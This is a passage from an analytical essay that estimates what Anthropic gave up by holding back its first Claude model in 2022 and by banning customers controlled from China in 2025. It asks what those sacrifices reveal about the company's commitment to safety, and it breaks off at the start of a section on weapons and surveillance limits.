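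It is also unclear how long the shortage will last. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* raises the possibility that demand is nearing saturation. Large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing staff towards in-house tools, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon*. The spending on short-term capacity suggests that Anthropic still had too little in the third quarter, but much more is due to arrive in 2027.

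The shortage looks real for decisions made in 2025 and most of 2026. None of this evidence covers 2022, so an estimate for that year can't rely on it.

### When a shortage would shrink a loss

An analyst explains in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that a company short of capacity can limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity elsewhere. The amount the company saves by turning down business depends on which of these it does.

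If new customers are waiting, the company can give one of them the refused customer's place and lose almost nothing. If it has been limiting people on free accounts or flat monthly subscriptions, it can relax those limits. That brings in little money immediately, but it may keep some subscribers who would have left.

If the company has been renting extra chips at short notice, it can rent fewer when it refuses a customer. Suppose the invented customer would have needed short-term capacity costing $240 million instead of $150 million. The contract would then have earned $60 million in profit, so refusing it costs $60 million even if no other customer replaces this one.

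Anthropic may also use the freed capacity itself. It treats its chips as a single pool for all its work, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least 66% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Freed capacity that goes to research replaces none of the lost revenue, but the company gains research that it presumably values more than selling the capacity to another customer.

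Without a shortage of computing capacity, refusing a customer can cost a company more than the lost profit margin, because it may have to pay for chips whether or not it uses them. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft large minimum payments, mostly regardless of how much capacity it uses. It told investors that the capacity it bought ahead of time "did not fluctuate with in-period demand". The table shows how much this affects the loss from refusing the invented contract, assuming that computing is the only cost of serving the customer.

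| Other customers buy | The company pays for the unused capacity | Lost revenue | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the freed capacity | No | $60 million | $30 million |
| 80% of the freed capacity | Yes | $60 million | $60 million |
| None of it | No | $300 million | $150 million |
| None of it | Yes | $300 million | $300 million |

The same refusal can therefore cost $30 million or $300 million in profit. Anyone who cites the shortage to dismiss a sacrifice should show that the freed capacity went to paying customers or saved the company expensive rentals. Defending the full $300 million figure requires showing that the chips would have sat idle and that the company couldn't have stopped paying for them.

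The shortage doesn't matter when earning the refused money would have required no extra computing. For example, if the company turns down a fee for showing an advertisement beside an answer it was going to give anyway, it frees no computing capacity to sell elsewhere.

### What the company expected when it decided

A decision can reveal something about motive only through what the decision-makers knew or believed. Suppose the invented company thought it equally likely that it would resell 80% of the freed capacity or none of it, and that it could stop paying for whatever it didn't use. It would lose $30 million in profit in the first case and $150 million in the second, so its expected loss was $90 million. That is the figure to use in judging its motive. If demand later collapsed and the company lost $150 million, the larger loss would reflect bad luck and wouldn't show that its executives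 were more committed to safety.

Anthropic's expectations are hard to reconstruct because its business changed so quickly. By April 2026 its run rate had passed $30 billion, more than three times its level at the end of 2025, according to The Decoder. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the amount of computing power the company would need had become a "cone of uncertainty", so wide that "it's hard to avoid making a mistake". Anyone who uses demand in 2026 to estimate the revenue lost from a refusal in 2025 is assuming that Anthropic's executives foresaw growth that Amodei said he couldn't predict.

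The best evidence of how much revenue a company expected would be forecasts or board papers written before the decision. Outsiders rarely get these, so they have to rely on public statements and sales figures from the time. An estimate that an executive first gives a year later deserves more suspicion, because by then the executive knows which account sounds best.

Later costs become relevant if the company reconsiders its decision. It can reverse a standing refusal at any time, and each time it considers doing so, it has new information about how much revenue it is giving up. If it keeps a restriction after the cost has risen tenfold, that is evidence about its motives at that later date, but it doesn't show that the company would have accepted the higher cost at the start.

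### How far to trust a figure

Sources for such an estimate can be ranked by how much a false statement would harm the person making it. An interview ranks lowest, because an executive who exaggerates in conversation can later say the figure was rough, and few listeners will check it. A post on the company's website is a little better, because it stays on record in words the company chose, and consumer-protection regulators can act if it deceives customers. A briefing to a newspaper ranks slightly higher when the executive gives a specific figure, because reporters can check it with other people and publish a correction that names the executive. Much of that advantage disappears if the executive speaks anonymously.

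A sworn court declaration ranks much higher, because lying in one is perjury, a crime that can lead to prison, and the opposing lawyers have every reason to look for errors. A securities filing ranks highest. Investors who sue over an important false statement in it needn't prove that the company meant to deceive them. Regulators' staff can also ask a company to substantiate its claims before the filing becomes public, as National Law Review explains, and Anthropic's draft went through five confidential amendments. But Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that no regulator has judged its accuracy, and the third-quarter figures added in November are unaudited.

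These penalties apply to false statements of fact and do much less to discourage slanted forecasts. A company has an incentive to predict large losses when it sues over lost business, and it is hard to prove that an honest-sounding prediction was a lie. A figure deserves extra weight when it works against the speaker, such as when a company suing for damages admits that it replaced most of the lost sales.

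A company's filings record the sales it made, so figures for sales it refused usually have to come from an executive or a court declaration. An estimate can combine audited revenue with a guess from an interview, which makes it no more reliable than the guess. If the invented company's $300 million came from an interview and could be off by 50% either way, its lost profit could be anywhere from $15 million to $45 million, rather than $30 million. Uncertainty about how much capacity it resold would widen that range.

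## Holding back Claude in 2022

When Anthropic decided not to release its first chatbot, it had about 50 employees and no products for sale. Outsiders therefore have no sales figures from that time and can only guess what the company could have earned. They learned of the decision only afterwards, so Anthropic can hardly have made it to send them a message.

### The order of events

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) appears to be the first public account of the delay. Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and "decided to prioritize using it for safety research rather than public deployments". It had since begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed.

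| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude |
| Summer 2022 | Amodei decides against releasing it |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic discloses the delay |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic offers Claude to businesses and developers; OpenAI releases its next model, GPT-4 |
| 11 July 2023 | Anthropic opens a Claude website to the public in the United States and Britain |

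Some public evidence supports Anthropic's account of the early model. In April 2022 its researchers published a paper about training a chat assistant to be helpful and harmless, using conversations with paid testers. The paper doesn't use the name Claude, and a research model needs more work before it becomes a product, but the paper shows that Anthropic had a working chatbot months before ChatGPT was released. By early 2023 a few partner companies, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, were trying Claude in a closed trial.

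Perrigo, in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 profile for TIME magazine, dates the decision to hold back Claude to about three months before ChatGPT's release. In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Amodei said the delay lasted roughly six months. That is about right, counting from late summer 2022 to Claude's launch in March 2023.

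But only half of that time came before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Amodei says Anthropic waited to avoid starting a race, and with that release OpenAI had started one. Anthropic took another three and a half months to offer Claude to businesses, and more than seven to open it to the public. Fear of starting a race can't explain those months, but further testing could, as could a shortage of staff or chips, or an unfinished product.

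Anthropic's explanation has also changed in emphasis, though its accounts are compatible. In 2023 it wrote mainly about safety research, but added that it tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", meaning abilities at the limit of what any system can do. It didn't mention lost money when explaining the delay that year. At CFR, Amodei said the company hadn't been sure of the model's safety properties, or whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. By 2026 the race had become the main reason given.

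### The claim that it cost billions

Perrigo wrote that the decision "likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars", without giving a calculation. He also disclosed that Salesforce, whose chief executive owns TIME, had invested in Anthropic.

In February 2026, on the Indian investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast, Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said that "we probably ceded the lead on consumer AI because of that", but he gave no figure. The quotes come from The Singju Post's *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei* (2026), an unofficial transcript. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) reported the same remarks.

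Holding back Claude could hardly have cost Anthropic billions in sales before TIME published its profile. Anthropic's filings show total revenue of less than half a billion dollars for 2023 and 2024. If it had launched six months earlier and grown at the same pace, it would have sold at most a few hundred million dollars more by then. An earlier launch would have brought in billions only if Anthropic had taken most of OpenAI's business. Press reports in 2024 put OpenAI's expected sales for that whole year at about $3.7 billion.

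Perrigo may have meant the value of the company, which would make his estimate easier to defend. In early 2024 investors valued OpenAI at $80 billion or more and Anthropic at about $18 billion. If an earlier launch would have given Anthropic a 1 in 20 chance of reaching OpenAI's valuation, the delay cost its shareholders about $3 billion on average. That figure depends almost entirely on the 1 in 20 chance, which is a guess.

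### What a company of 50 people could have sold

According to Dubach's *Two Anthropics*, Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. It raised another $580 million in April 2022, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, FTX. That was plenty for a research company, but a popular free chatbot could have used it up quickly. Altman said in December 2022 that each ChatGPT conversation cost OpenAI single-digit cents. At 3 cents each, ten million conversations a day would cost about $110 million a year, or 16% of what Anthropic had raised in those two rounds.

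OpenAI had the use of Microsoft's data centres and still turned users away at busy times that winter. ChatGPT was free at first, and OpenAI began charging $20 a month for a better version only in February 2023. A similar launch by Anthropic would probably have lost money for months, so the delay may have saved the company money in the short run.

But a small company could still have launched a chatbot. Character.AI, a start-up founded by two former Google researchers in late 2021, opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022. And the main benefit of launching first was investment, which could have paid for the chips. Microsoft announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI less than two months after ChatGPT appeared.

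OpenAI's lead in consumer AI also proved durable. ChatGPT became the product most people associate with AI, and in mid-2025 OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $10 billion, compared with somewhat above $4 billion for Anthropic. Yet by 2026 Anthropic's revenue had passed OpenAI's, mainly because of its sales to businesses. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* describes Claude as many companies' preferred AI. Businesses can compare models and switch between them, as Retool did during Claude's outages, so being first matters less to them than to people who open the same app every day out of habit.

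Anthropic's later growth doesn't mean that the delay cost it nothing, though some sceptics might conclude that it does. If the company had won consumers as well, it might now be larger still. It might also have spent its early years serving free users and never built the coding tools that made its money. Nobody can know which, and in the summer of 2022 Amodei couldn't foresee ChatGPT's success or Anthropic's later growth.

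### Other reasons to wait

The simplest alternative explanation is that Claude wasn't ready. Anthropic's small size and its slow launch after ChatGPT both support this. But ChatGPT wasn't a finished product either. OpenAI called it a "research preview" and released it with well-known faults. Anthropic could have done the same with Claude if it had been eager to be first.

Anthropic may instead have held Claude back to avoid embarrassment. Google had a capable chatbot called LaMDA by 2021 and kept it from general release, partly because its executives worried about the company's reputation. In November 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientists, three days after putting it online, because users had shown that it confidently made things up. So a company could have kept a chatbot private that year without any special concern about catastrophe.

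But Google had a search business to protect, while Anthropic was an unknown company with no customers to lose and far more to gain from attention. OpenAI and Character.AI are closer comparisons, and both released chatbots. This is the best evidence that an opportunist in Anthropic's position would have released Claude, though two companies are a very small sample.

Anthropic also had a selfish reason to fear a race. Perrigo describes it as the smallest and least well-financed of the companies building the most advanced models, and a spending contest favours whoever has the most to spend. Amodei compared his choice to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both betray than if neither does. Holding back works only if the others hold back too, and OpenAI didn't. The Atlantic reported in 2023 that OpenAI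 had launched ChatGPT partly because its staff heard rumours of a chatbot at Anthropic. Amodei estimates that the delay "probably" gained the world a few months.

Hindsight is harder to rule out. The decision looks like a great sacrifice only because ChatGPT succeeded, and even people at OpenAI hadn't expected success on that scale. If Amodei thought that Claude would interest a few thousand enthusiasts, he gave up very little. One reply is that if he feared starting a race, he must have expected more demand than that, since a product that nobody wants doesn't start one. He therefore either believed in both the danger and the commercial value or in neither.

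Some evidence of that fear comes from before ChatGPT. The writer Gwern Branwen recalled in 2024 discussing the company's plans with Amodei in late October 2022. He understood that Anthropic would build the most advanced models for safety research, release only second-best ones, and wait for someone else to move first. If he remembered correctly, Amodei described this policy a month before ChatGPT, when Anthropic had no lost revenue to justify. But Branwen wrote this down 16 months after the conversation, when the story of the delay was already public.

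Start-ups committed to safety were probably more likely than opportunists to delay a release, though not overwhelmingly. If they were twice as likely, a reader who began with 50% confidence that Anthropic was committed to safety should raise that to about 67%.

### A delay that few people could see

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner viewed the delay more favourably in their 2023 report for CSET. They argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more believable by accepting the loss of future revenue, and had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to provoke among its rivals. They thought Anthropic wanted to encourage responsible habits across the industry and did not expect to recover the lost revenue through a larger market share.

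Toner was then a director of OpenAI, and Altman complained to her that the report criticised his company while praising its competitor. He tried to have her removed from the board. That November, the board dismissed him for not being candid with it. He returned within days, and Toner left the board.

CSET's paper also notes that Anthropic put its explanation in the middle of a long essay, where hardly anyone saw it. That is an odd way to send a signal, and for most of a year the public didn't know Anthropic had held the model back. Kamath, introducing the podcast, wrote that Anthropic had "secretly withheld" it. The paper does allow for this in its general discussion, which says that "not all signals are intentional".

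An action can be good evidence without being a signal, and secrecy may even make it better evidence, because an opportunist has little reason to give up money when nobody is looking. Suppose being believed is worth 100 to a company, but it expects only a 20% chance that outsiders will hear about its sacrifice. The expected reward is then 20, so an opportunist would refuse any sacrifice that costs more than that, while a company acting on conscience would make the same choice whether or not it expected outsiders to find out.

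One weakness of this argument is that Anthropic could wait to see whether the sacrifice looked impressive before disclosing it. If ChatGPT had flopped, Anthropic would have had no reason to mention the delay. It disclosed it six days before launching Claude, when it needed to explain why a company worried about AI was releasing a chatbot.

The other weakness is that the people whose support Anthropic most needed in 2022 may have known about the delay. Much of its early money came from investors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes catastrophic risks from AI seriously. Many early employees had the same ties. An opportunistic company would have wanted to impress these people long before it cared what the public thought. It is unclear how many investors knew, but employees certainly did, and Amodei told CFR that the delay "set the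 culture of the company".

Amodei has since regularly cited the delay in Anthropic's defence. He brought it up at CFR after his interviewer raised the suspicion that the company's mission was marketing, and again on Kamath's podcast while asking listeners to "judge us by our actions". Citing it in Anthropic's defence can't change why he made the decision, but it gives him a reason to describe the cost as large.

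### Whether Anthropic promised to stay behind

The delay left some people with the impression that Anthropic would never be the company to push AI forward. *Core views on AI safety* encouraged that impression. It said Anthropic seldom published research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The remark was about publishing, but readers could easily take it as a policy on releases.

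Employees seem to have said similar things in private. A commenter in *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, had recently heard from an employee that the company wanted to be near the front but "not at the actual front of the pack", to avoid speeding up the race. The commenter was already uneasy because Claude, when Anthropic released it, seemed to have been ahead of anything the public could use. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the essay, Matuschak objected that the essay never discussed incentives. He expected the founders, funders and employees to face enormous pressure to go faster, and thought any claim that they would resist it needed a long justification.

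Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, came away from talking to Amodei with the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post adds that this was never a hard public commitment.

The first two generations of Claude fitted that impression, since neither was as capable overall as GPT-4. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and announced that the largest version, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". It was debatable whether this meaningfully advanced the frontier, because Opus beat the published scores of the original GPT-4, which was a year old, but a newer version of GPT-4 did better on some of the same tests.

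Some people defended the release on its merits. *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post from April 2024, argued that investors would put less money into OpenAI if it had several equal rivals than if it had a monopoly on the best model. Critics replied in the comments that this did not address their accusation that Anthropic had told an investor one thing in private and its customers another in public.

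An Anthropic employee who joined the argument said that before Claude 3 he had heard of the supposed promise only once, from someone outside the company. He said colleagues used to talk about thinking carefully about when to release models, but never as a commitment. He attributed the confusion to "honest miscommunication" that grew as people repeated it. Another commenter said that a different employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022. When shown a direct quotation, the first employee disputed that description.

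A third participant thought the idea implausible, because no company with hundreds of staff and billions in investment could keep such a promise for long. Someone may still have made the promise, even if that was a good reason not to rely on it. In a pitch deck that leaked in 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A company could train the best model and keep it private, so the deck doesn't strictly contradict what Moskovitz and Gwern understood. Still, few investors would put billions into a company that planned always to sell the second-best product.

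Nobody has produced a written promise, so the charge that Anthropic broke one is unproven. But Moskovitz and Gwern each formed much the same belief after speaking to Amodei himself, so rumour is unlikely to explain it. The belief also helped Anthropic. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contends that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models, and never clearly acknowledged a change. Anthropic most likely had a loose intention, described it more firmly to people who wanted to hear it, and didn't correct them when the intention lapsed.

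The release of Claude 3 is consistent with the reason Amodei now gives for the 2022 delay. He describes 2022 as a "one-time overhang", when a few companies could see how powerful the models were and the public couldn't, until OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But if the overhang could happen only once, the delay is a poor guide to what Anthropic does when it leads an open race. In 2024 Anthropic believed it had such a lead and advertised it. It restricted releases again in 2026, mainly because of what the models could do in a cyberattack.

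## Refusing customers controlled from China and other adversary states

On September 4, 2025, Anthropic banned business customers controlled from China. It had more than 300,000 business customers by then. The lost sales are easier to estimate than those from 2022, when Anthropic held back its first chatbot and had no customers. Still, every figure for the sales lost to the ban comes from Anthropic.

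### What the rule forbids

Companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already had no access to Anthropic's commercial services, according to CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities*. But that ban depended on where the customer was, and Chinese groups got round it by buying through subsidiaries in other countries. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed this gap by excluding any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a country where Anthropic doesn't sell, wherever the organisation operates. That includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a country.

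Read literally, the rule covers Riot Games, the Los Angeles maker of League of Legends, because the Chinese group Tencent owns all of it. A company in which Tencent held 40% would pass the ownership test, but Anthropic could still exclude it if Tencent controlled it. Indirect ownership is harder to judge. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a Singapore firm that owns 70% of a London one, the Beijing company controls the London firm but has only a 42% stake in it. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it would treat such a case.

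The rule also applies to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, The Decoder reports. Cloud marketplaces handled almost half of Anthropic's sales in 2025, so exempting those customers would have left a large gap. Press reports named ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the groups that could lose access.

### What OpenAI and Google did

OpenAI and Google also kept their chatbots out of mainland China, but they based their restrictions on location. In June 2024 OpenAI told software developers in China and other unsupported countries that it would start blocking their traffic on 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud, said its service for eligible Chinese customers would not change.

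Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who spent 15 years at international firms in China, told AFP that Anthropic's ban was the first "formal, public prohibition of this kind" by a major US AI company. That December, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic was the only developer of the most advanced models to exclude companies by ownership (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Chhabra had an interest in making that contrast, but knowingly misleading Congress is a crime, so his statement deserves more weight than an interview.

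Google and OpenAI didn't take the same step, which is some evidence that an opportunist wouldn't have either. The comparison is imperfect because the step might have been harder for them. Google sells advertising and cloud services to many Chinese companies that do business abroad, and banning them from using its AI could have put that income at risk. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's cooperation to cut off customers who bought through Microsoft's cloud.

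### Where the figure comes from

The first estimate came on the day of the announcement, when an unnamed Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the effect on revenue would be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Almost six months later, during the dispute with the Pentagon, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic "chose to forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

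He repeated the figure in a Bloomberg interview published on 17 June 2026 and transcribed as *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He said the decision had cost several hundred million dollars "back when several hundred million dollars was a significant fraction of ...". TweakTown's *Anthropic says blocking China from Claude cost it hundreds of millions* quotes the remark and his explanation that Anthropic wanted to send the message that "we're different".

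None of the three statements gives the period covered or the method used. The figure could be one year's lost sales, all sales lost since the ban, or a forecast covering several years. The estimate also seems to have grown. "Low hundreds of millions" suggests roughly $100 million to $300 million, while most people would take "several hundred million" to mean at least $300 million. Anthropic's sales rose quickly between the two statements, so its estimate of what the refused customers would have spent could have risen too. Or the later statement may have exaggerated the figure.

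Amodei also changed how he described the customers, calling them firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The rule covers ordinary private companies with a Chinese parent, whether or not they have particular ties to the party. His wording made the decision sound more like a security measure, which suited a statement addressed to the Pentagon.

The figure for sales lost to the 2025 rule does not seem to appear in the S-1, where errors carry heavier penalties. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) summarises the S-1's disclosures about China, from distillation to the risk of a blockade of Taiwan, and includes no estimate of those lost sales.

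### Whether the figure is plausible

Cook expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest, because US providers already faced barriers in China and Chinese groups were choosing local AI anyway. Anthropic's customer numbers also make the figure look high. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a little over 950 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2025. If the refused customers were worth $1 million a year each, losing $200 million a year would have meant refusing 200 of them, equal to about a fifth of that group.

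But a single very large customer could account for most of the money. The Information reported in 2024 that TikTok, then owned by China's ByteDance, was paying Microsoft nearly $20 million a month for OpenAI's models, a rate of nearly $240 million a year. Nobody has shown that Anthropic had such a customer, but the example makes the company's figure believable.

If we take the forgone revenue to be $200 million to $500 million, and assume this means one year's sales, the relative size of the sacrifice depends on which revenue figure we compare it with. The table uses the filed figures, except for the run rate, which Anthropic announced two days before the ban.

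| Revenue used for comparison | Amount | $200 million as a share | $500 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025, doubled | $2.32 billion | 9% | 22% |
| Run rate in August 2025 | $5 billion | 4% | 10% |
| Full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | 4% | 11% |
| Year to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The August run rate is the fairest comparison, since the executives knew it when they decided. The first-half figure was out of date by September. Annualised revenue had been only $1.4 billion in March, according to the newsletter Big Technology. Amodei's "significant fraction" is therefore accurate if the sum covers a single year. If it covers everything Anthropic lost in the first year under the rule, the right comparison is the last row, where even $500 million is only a little over 1% because revenue had grown.

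Because capacity was short, Anthropic could probably have resold much of what the refused customers would have used. If it resold 80% at the same price, it lost $40 million to $100 million in revenue, about 1% to 2% of the August run rate. The lost profit would then be $20 million to $50 million at a 50% margin, or $5 million to $12 million at the 12% margin of early 2025. With no resale and a 50% margin, the lost profit would be $100 million to $250 million, assuming Anthropic could stop paying for the idle chips.

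Anthropic had announced $13 billion in new funding that same week, so it could afford the largest of these losses. But even $100 million was more than a quarter of its 2024 revenue, and the executives couldn't be sure how much capacity they would resell.

### Customers who stayed and customers who left

Anthropic also gave up less revenue if some of the banned companies kept paying, and in July 2026 the Financial Times reported that several had. Ant, the Chinese payments group, gave employees corporate Claude accounts that they reached through an internal network connected to its Singapore entity, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*. Investing.com's *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) adds that ByteDance reimbursed engineers, presumably for access they had arranged themselves.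 Other companies got access through cloud providers.

Ant used almost exactly the method the rule was meant to stop, and it still worked ten months later. Anthropic may have missed it despite a careful search, or it may not have looked very hard at paying customers. The Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic was closing the loopholes, which a company that cared only about money would have had little reason to do. The timing weakens that point, since Washington had just shown that it would punish Anthropic over access by foreigners.

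Individuals in China also continued to use Claude through proxies, which disguise a user's location. Claude is especially popular with programmers there. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* said the company verifies identities and works to disrupt proxy networks. In its S-1, Anthropic admits that its compliance measures have not always worked, that outsiders have circumvented its controls, and that it has voluntarily disclosed some noncompliance. These admissions cover its export compliance generally, so they can't be used to estimate how much banned Chinese groups continued to spend.

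There is little evidence of where the other customers went. *Anthropic to Stop Selling AI Services to China-Owned Groups* (Hughes, 2025) reports that the executive who briefed the Financial Times expected some business to go to rivals. Chinese developers also competed for it. Within days, Zhipu, a Beijing company, advertised a scheme for moving Claude users to its own model. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba build their own models, so they could replace Claude in-house, though with something weaker.

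If most customers switched to another capable model, the ban did little to stop the military uses Anthropic worried about. Anthropic seems to have known this. According to the Financial Times, the executive said the company felt the move was necessary to highlight a significant problem. By that account, the rule was partly lobbying, meant to persuade the government and other AI companies to act.

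### Self-interested reasons for the rule

Anthropic openly stated one commercial motive. Its announcement warned that Chinese companies could distill Claude, meaning train their own models on its outputs to copy its abilities cheaply, and then compete with American firms worldwide. Chhabra told the Senate that Chinese developers used distillation to "freeload off of" American investment. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude.

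A supplier that cares only about profit will refuse a customer who is likely to copy its product. The best-known targets of the ban were all potential copiers, so Anthropic gave up the most revenue where it had the best commercial reason to do so. But if it only wanted to prevent copying, it could have banned AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned game studios, carmakers and shops. It excluded them all, perhaps because it had a wider purpose, or perhaps because a subsidiary could easily pass its access on to a parent that builds models.

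Fear of the law is a weaker explanation. "No one told us to do that," Amodei said to Bloomberg, and no American law then required AI companies to refuse customers just for having a Chinese owner. A Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts the transfer of certain data to people and companies with ties to China, but it is much narrower than a ban on selling to them. Late in September 2025 the Commerce Department adopted its own 50% ownership test, for subsidiaries of companies on its export blacklists. It suspended that test in November during a trade truce with Beijing, but Anthropic kept its rule.

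The legal danger became clearer on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred anyone who wasn't an American national from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the ban covered even foreign employees of US companies. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers until the department relented on 30 June. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) lists unauthorised Chinese access among the reported reasons for the ban. After that, even a company that cared only about its own interests would have wanted to keep Chinese companies out. Anthropic's continued adherence to its rule is therefore weaker evidence of its commitment to safety, though the ban can't explain the original decision, which Anthropic made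 nine months earlier.

Anthropic may also have wanted to please Washington, and it has certainly used the rule for that purpose. Chhabra cited it to senators as an example of putting "America's national security first", and Amodei cited it when the Pentagon threatened to cut Anthropic off. If Anthropic wanted goodwill, it got little from the White House. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists what followed: an order for federal agencies to stop using its models, the supply chain risk designation and the June export restrictions. But Anthropic may have expected more goodwill when it adopted the rule in September 2025.

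Amodei's behaviour on chips is better evidence against this theory. In January 2026, as President Trump was easing the ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, Amodei called such sales "crazy" and compared them to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). A company whose main aim was to stay on good terms with the administration would have kept quiet. He also contradicted Nvidia, which makes the chips and had agreed to invest in Anthropic two months earlier. Chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so his position isn't selfless, but he kept to it when it annoyed people Anthropic needed.

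### Whether the rule is about safety

Anthropic most likely believed in the rule, then, but it is less clear that the belief was about AI safety. The announcement discusses spying, military power and competition. It mentions safety only in connection with misuse by authoritarian states, and doesn't mention models escaping their makers' control. Anthropic has applied the same thinking to what Claude will do for customers. A spokesperson quoted by Fortune (2026) said that certain safeguards are meant to stop adversaries from using Claude to improve their own chips and erode the American lead. That concern is about American power, and it would remain even if all AI systems were safe.

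Anthropic replies that a democratic lead makes safety possible. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei argued that denying China the means to catch up gives democracies a buffer they can use to build AI more carefully. For example, if American companies were 12 months ahead, they could test a dangerous model for six extra months and still lead. With a three-month lead, they would have to skip some of the tests or fall behind.

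Amodei also doubts that Chinese developers would be careful if they led. In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, he discussed how DeepSeek's model would generate information about biological weapons.

The argument is coherent, but each step is open to dispute. Chips are scarce and hard to replace, so withholding them plausibly lengthens the American lead. Refusing to sell Claude lengthens it mainly by making distillation harder, and the developers Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had used fraudulent accounts anyway. A lead also helps safety only if the leaders use it to be more cautious, and competition among American companies gives each of them a reason not to. Excluding Chinese companies may even speed up the race by giving them another reason to build their own models, as the absence of ChatGPT in China already had. China's foreign ministry responded to the ban by repeating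 its opposition to the "weaponisation" of technology, which gives little reason to think the ban made an agreement on AI safety easier.

Anthropic also applies the principle more narrowly than it states it. It wrote about authoritarian regions in general, but it sells in several Gulf monarchies and has taken investment from the Gulf.

A patriotic company with no interest in safety could have adopted the same rule, and a company devoted to safety might have rejected it for fear of worsening the race. If we guess that 30 of 100 committed companies and 20 of 100 opportunists would have made this decision, a reader who began with 50% confidence that Anthropic is committed to safety should move to 60%. A reader who finds Amodei's argument about the lead convincing could reasonably go higher, because if he is right, more of the committed companies would have done the same.

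### Later requests from China

In spring 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials at a closed meeting in Singapore for access to Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had not released it to the public. Anthropic refused. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the White House was alarmed by it, according to a New York Times report relayed in TelecomLive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*.

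This refusal is consistent with the 2025 rule but adds almost no evidence about motive, because any American AI company in Anthropic's position would have done the same. There is no report that the think tank offered any money, and agreeing would have caused an uproar in Washington.

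## Limits on weapons and surveillance that rivals relaxed

In 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had public rules against using their AI for weapons. By May 2026 OpenAI, Google, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to let the US Defense Department use their models in classified systems for any lawful purpose. Only Anthropic refused, according to Fortune (2026). Comparing how companies responded to much the same choice can reveal something about motive. But the difference between Anthropic and its rivals is smaller than this suggests, because Anthropic had also loosened its rules and its rivals kept some of theirs in another form.

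### How the rules changed

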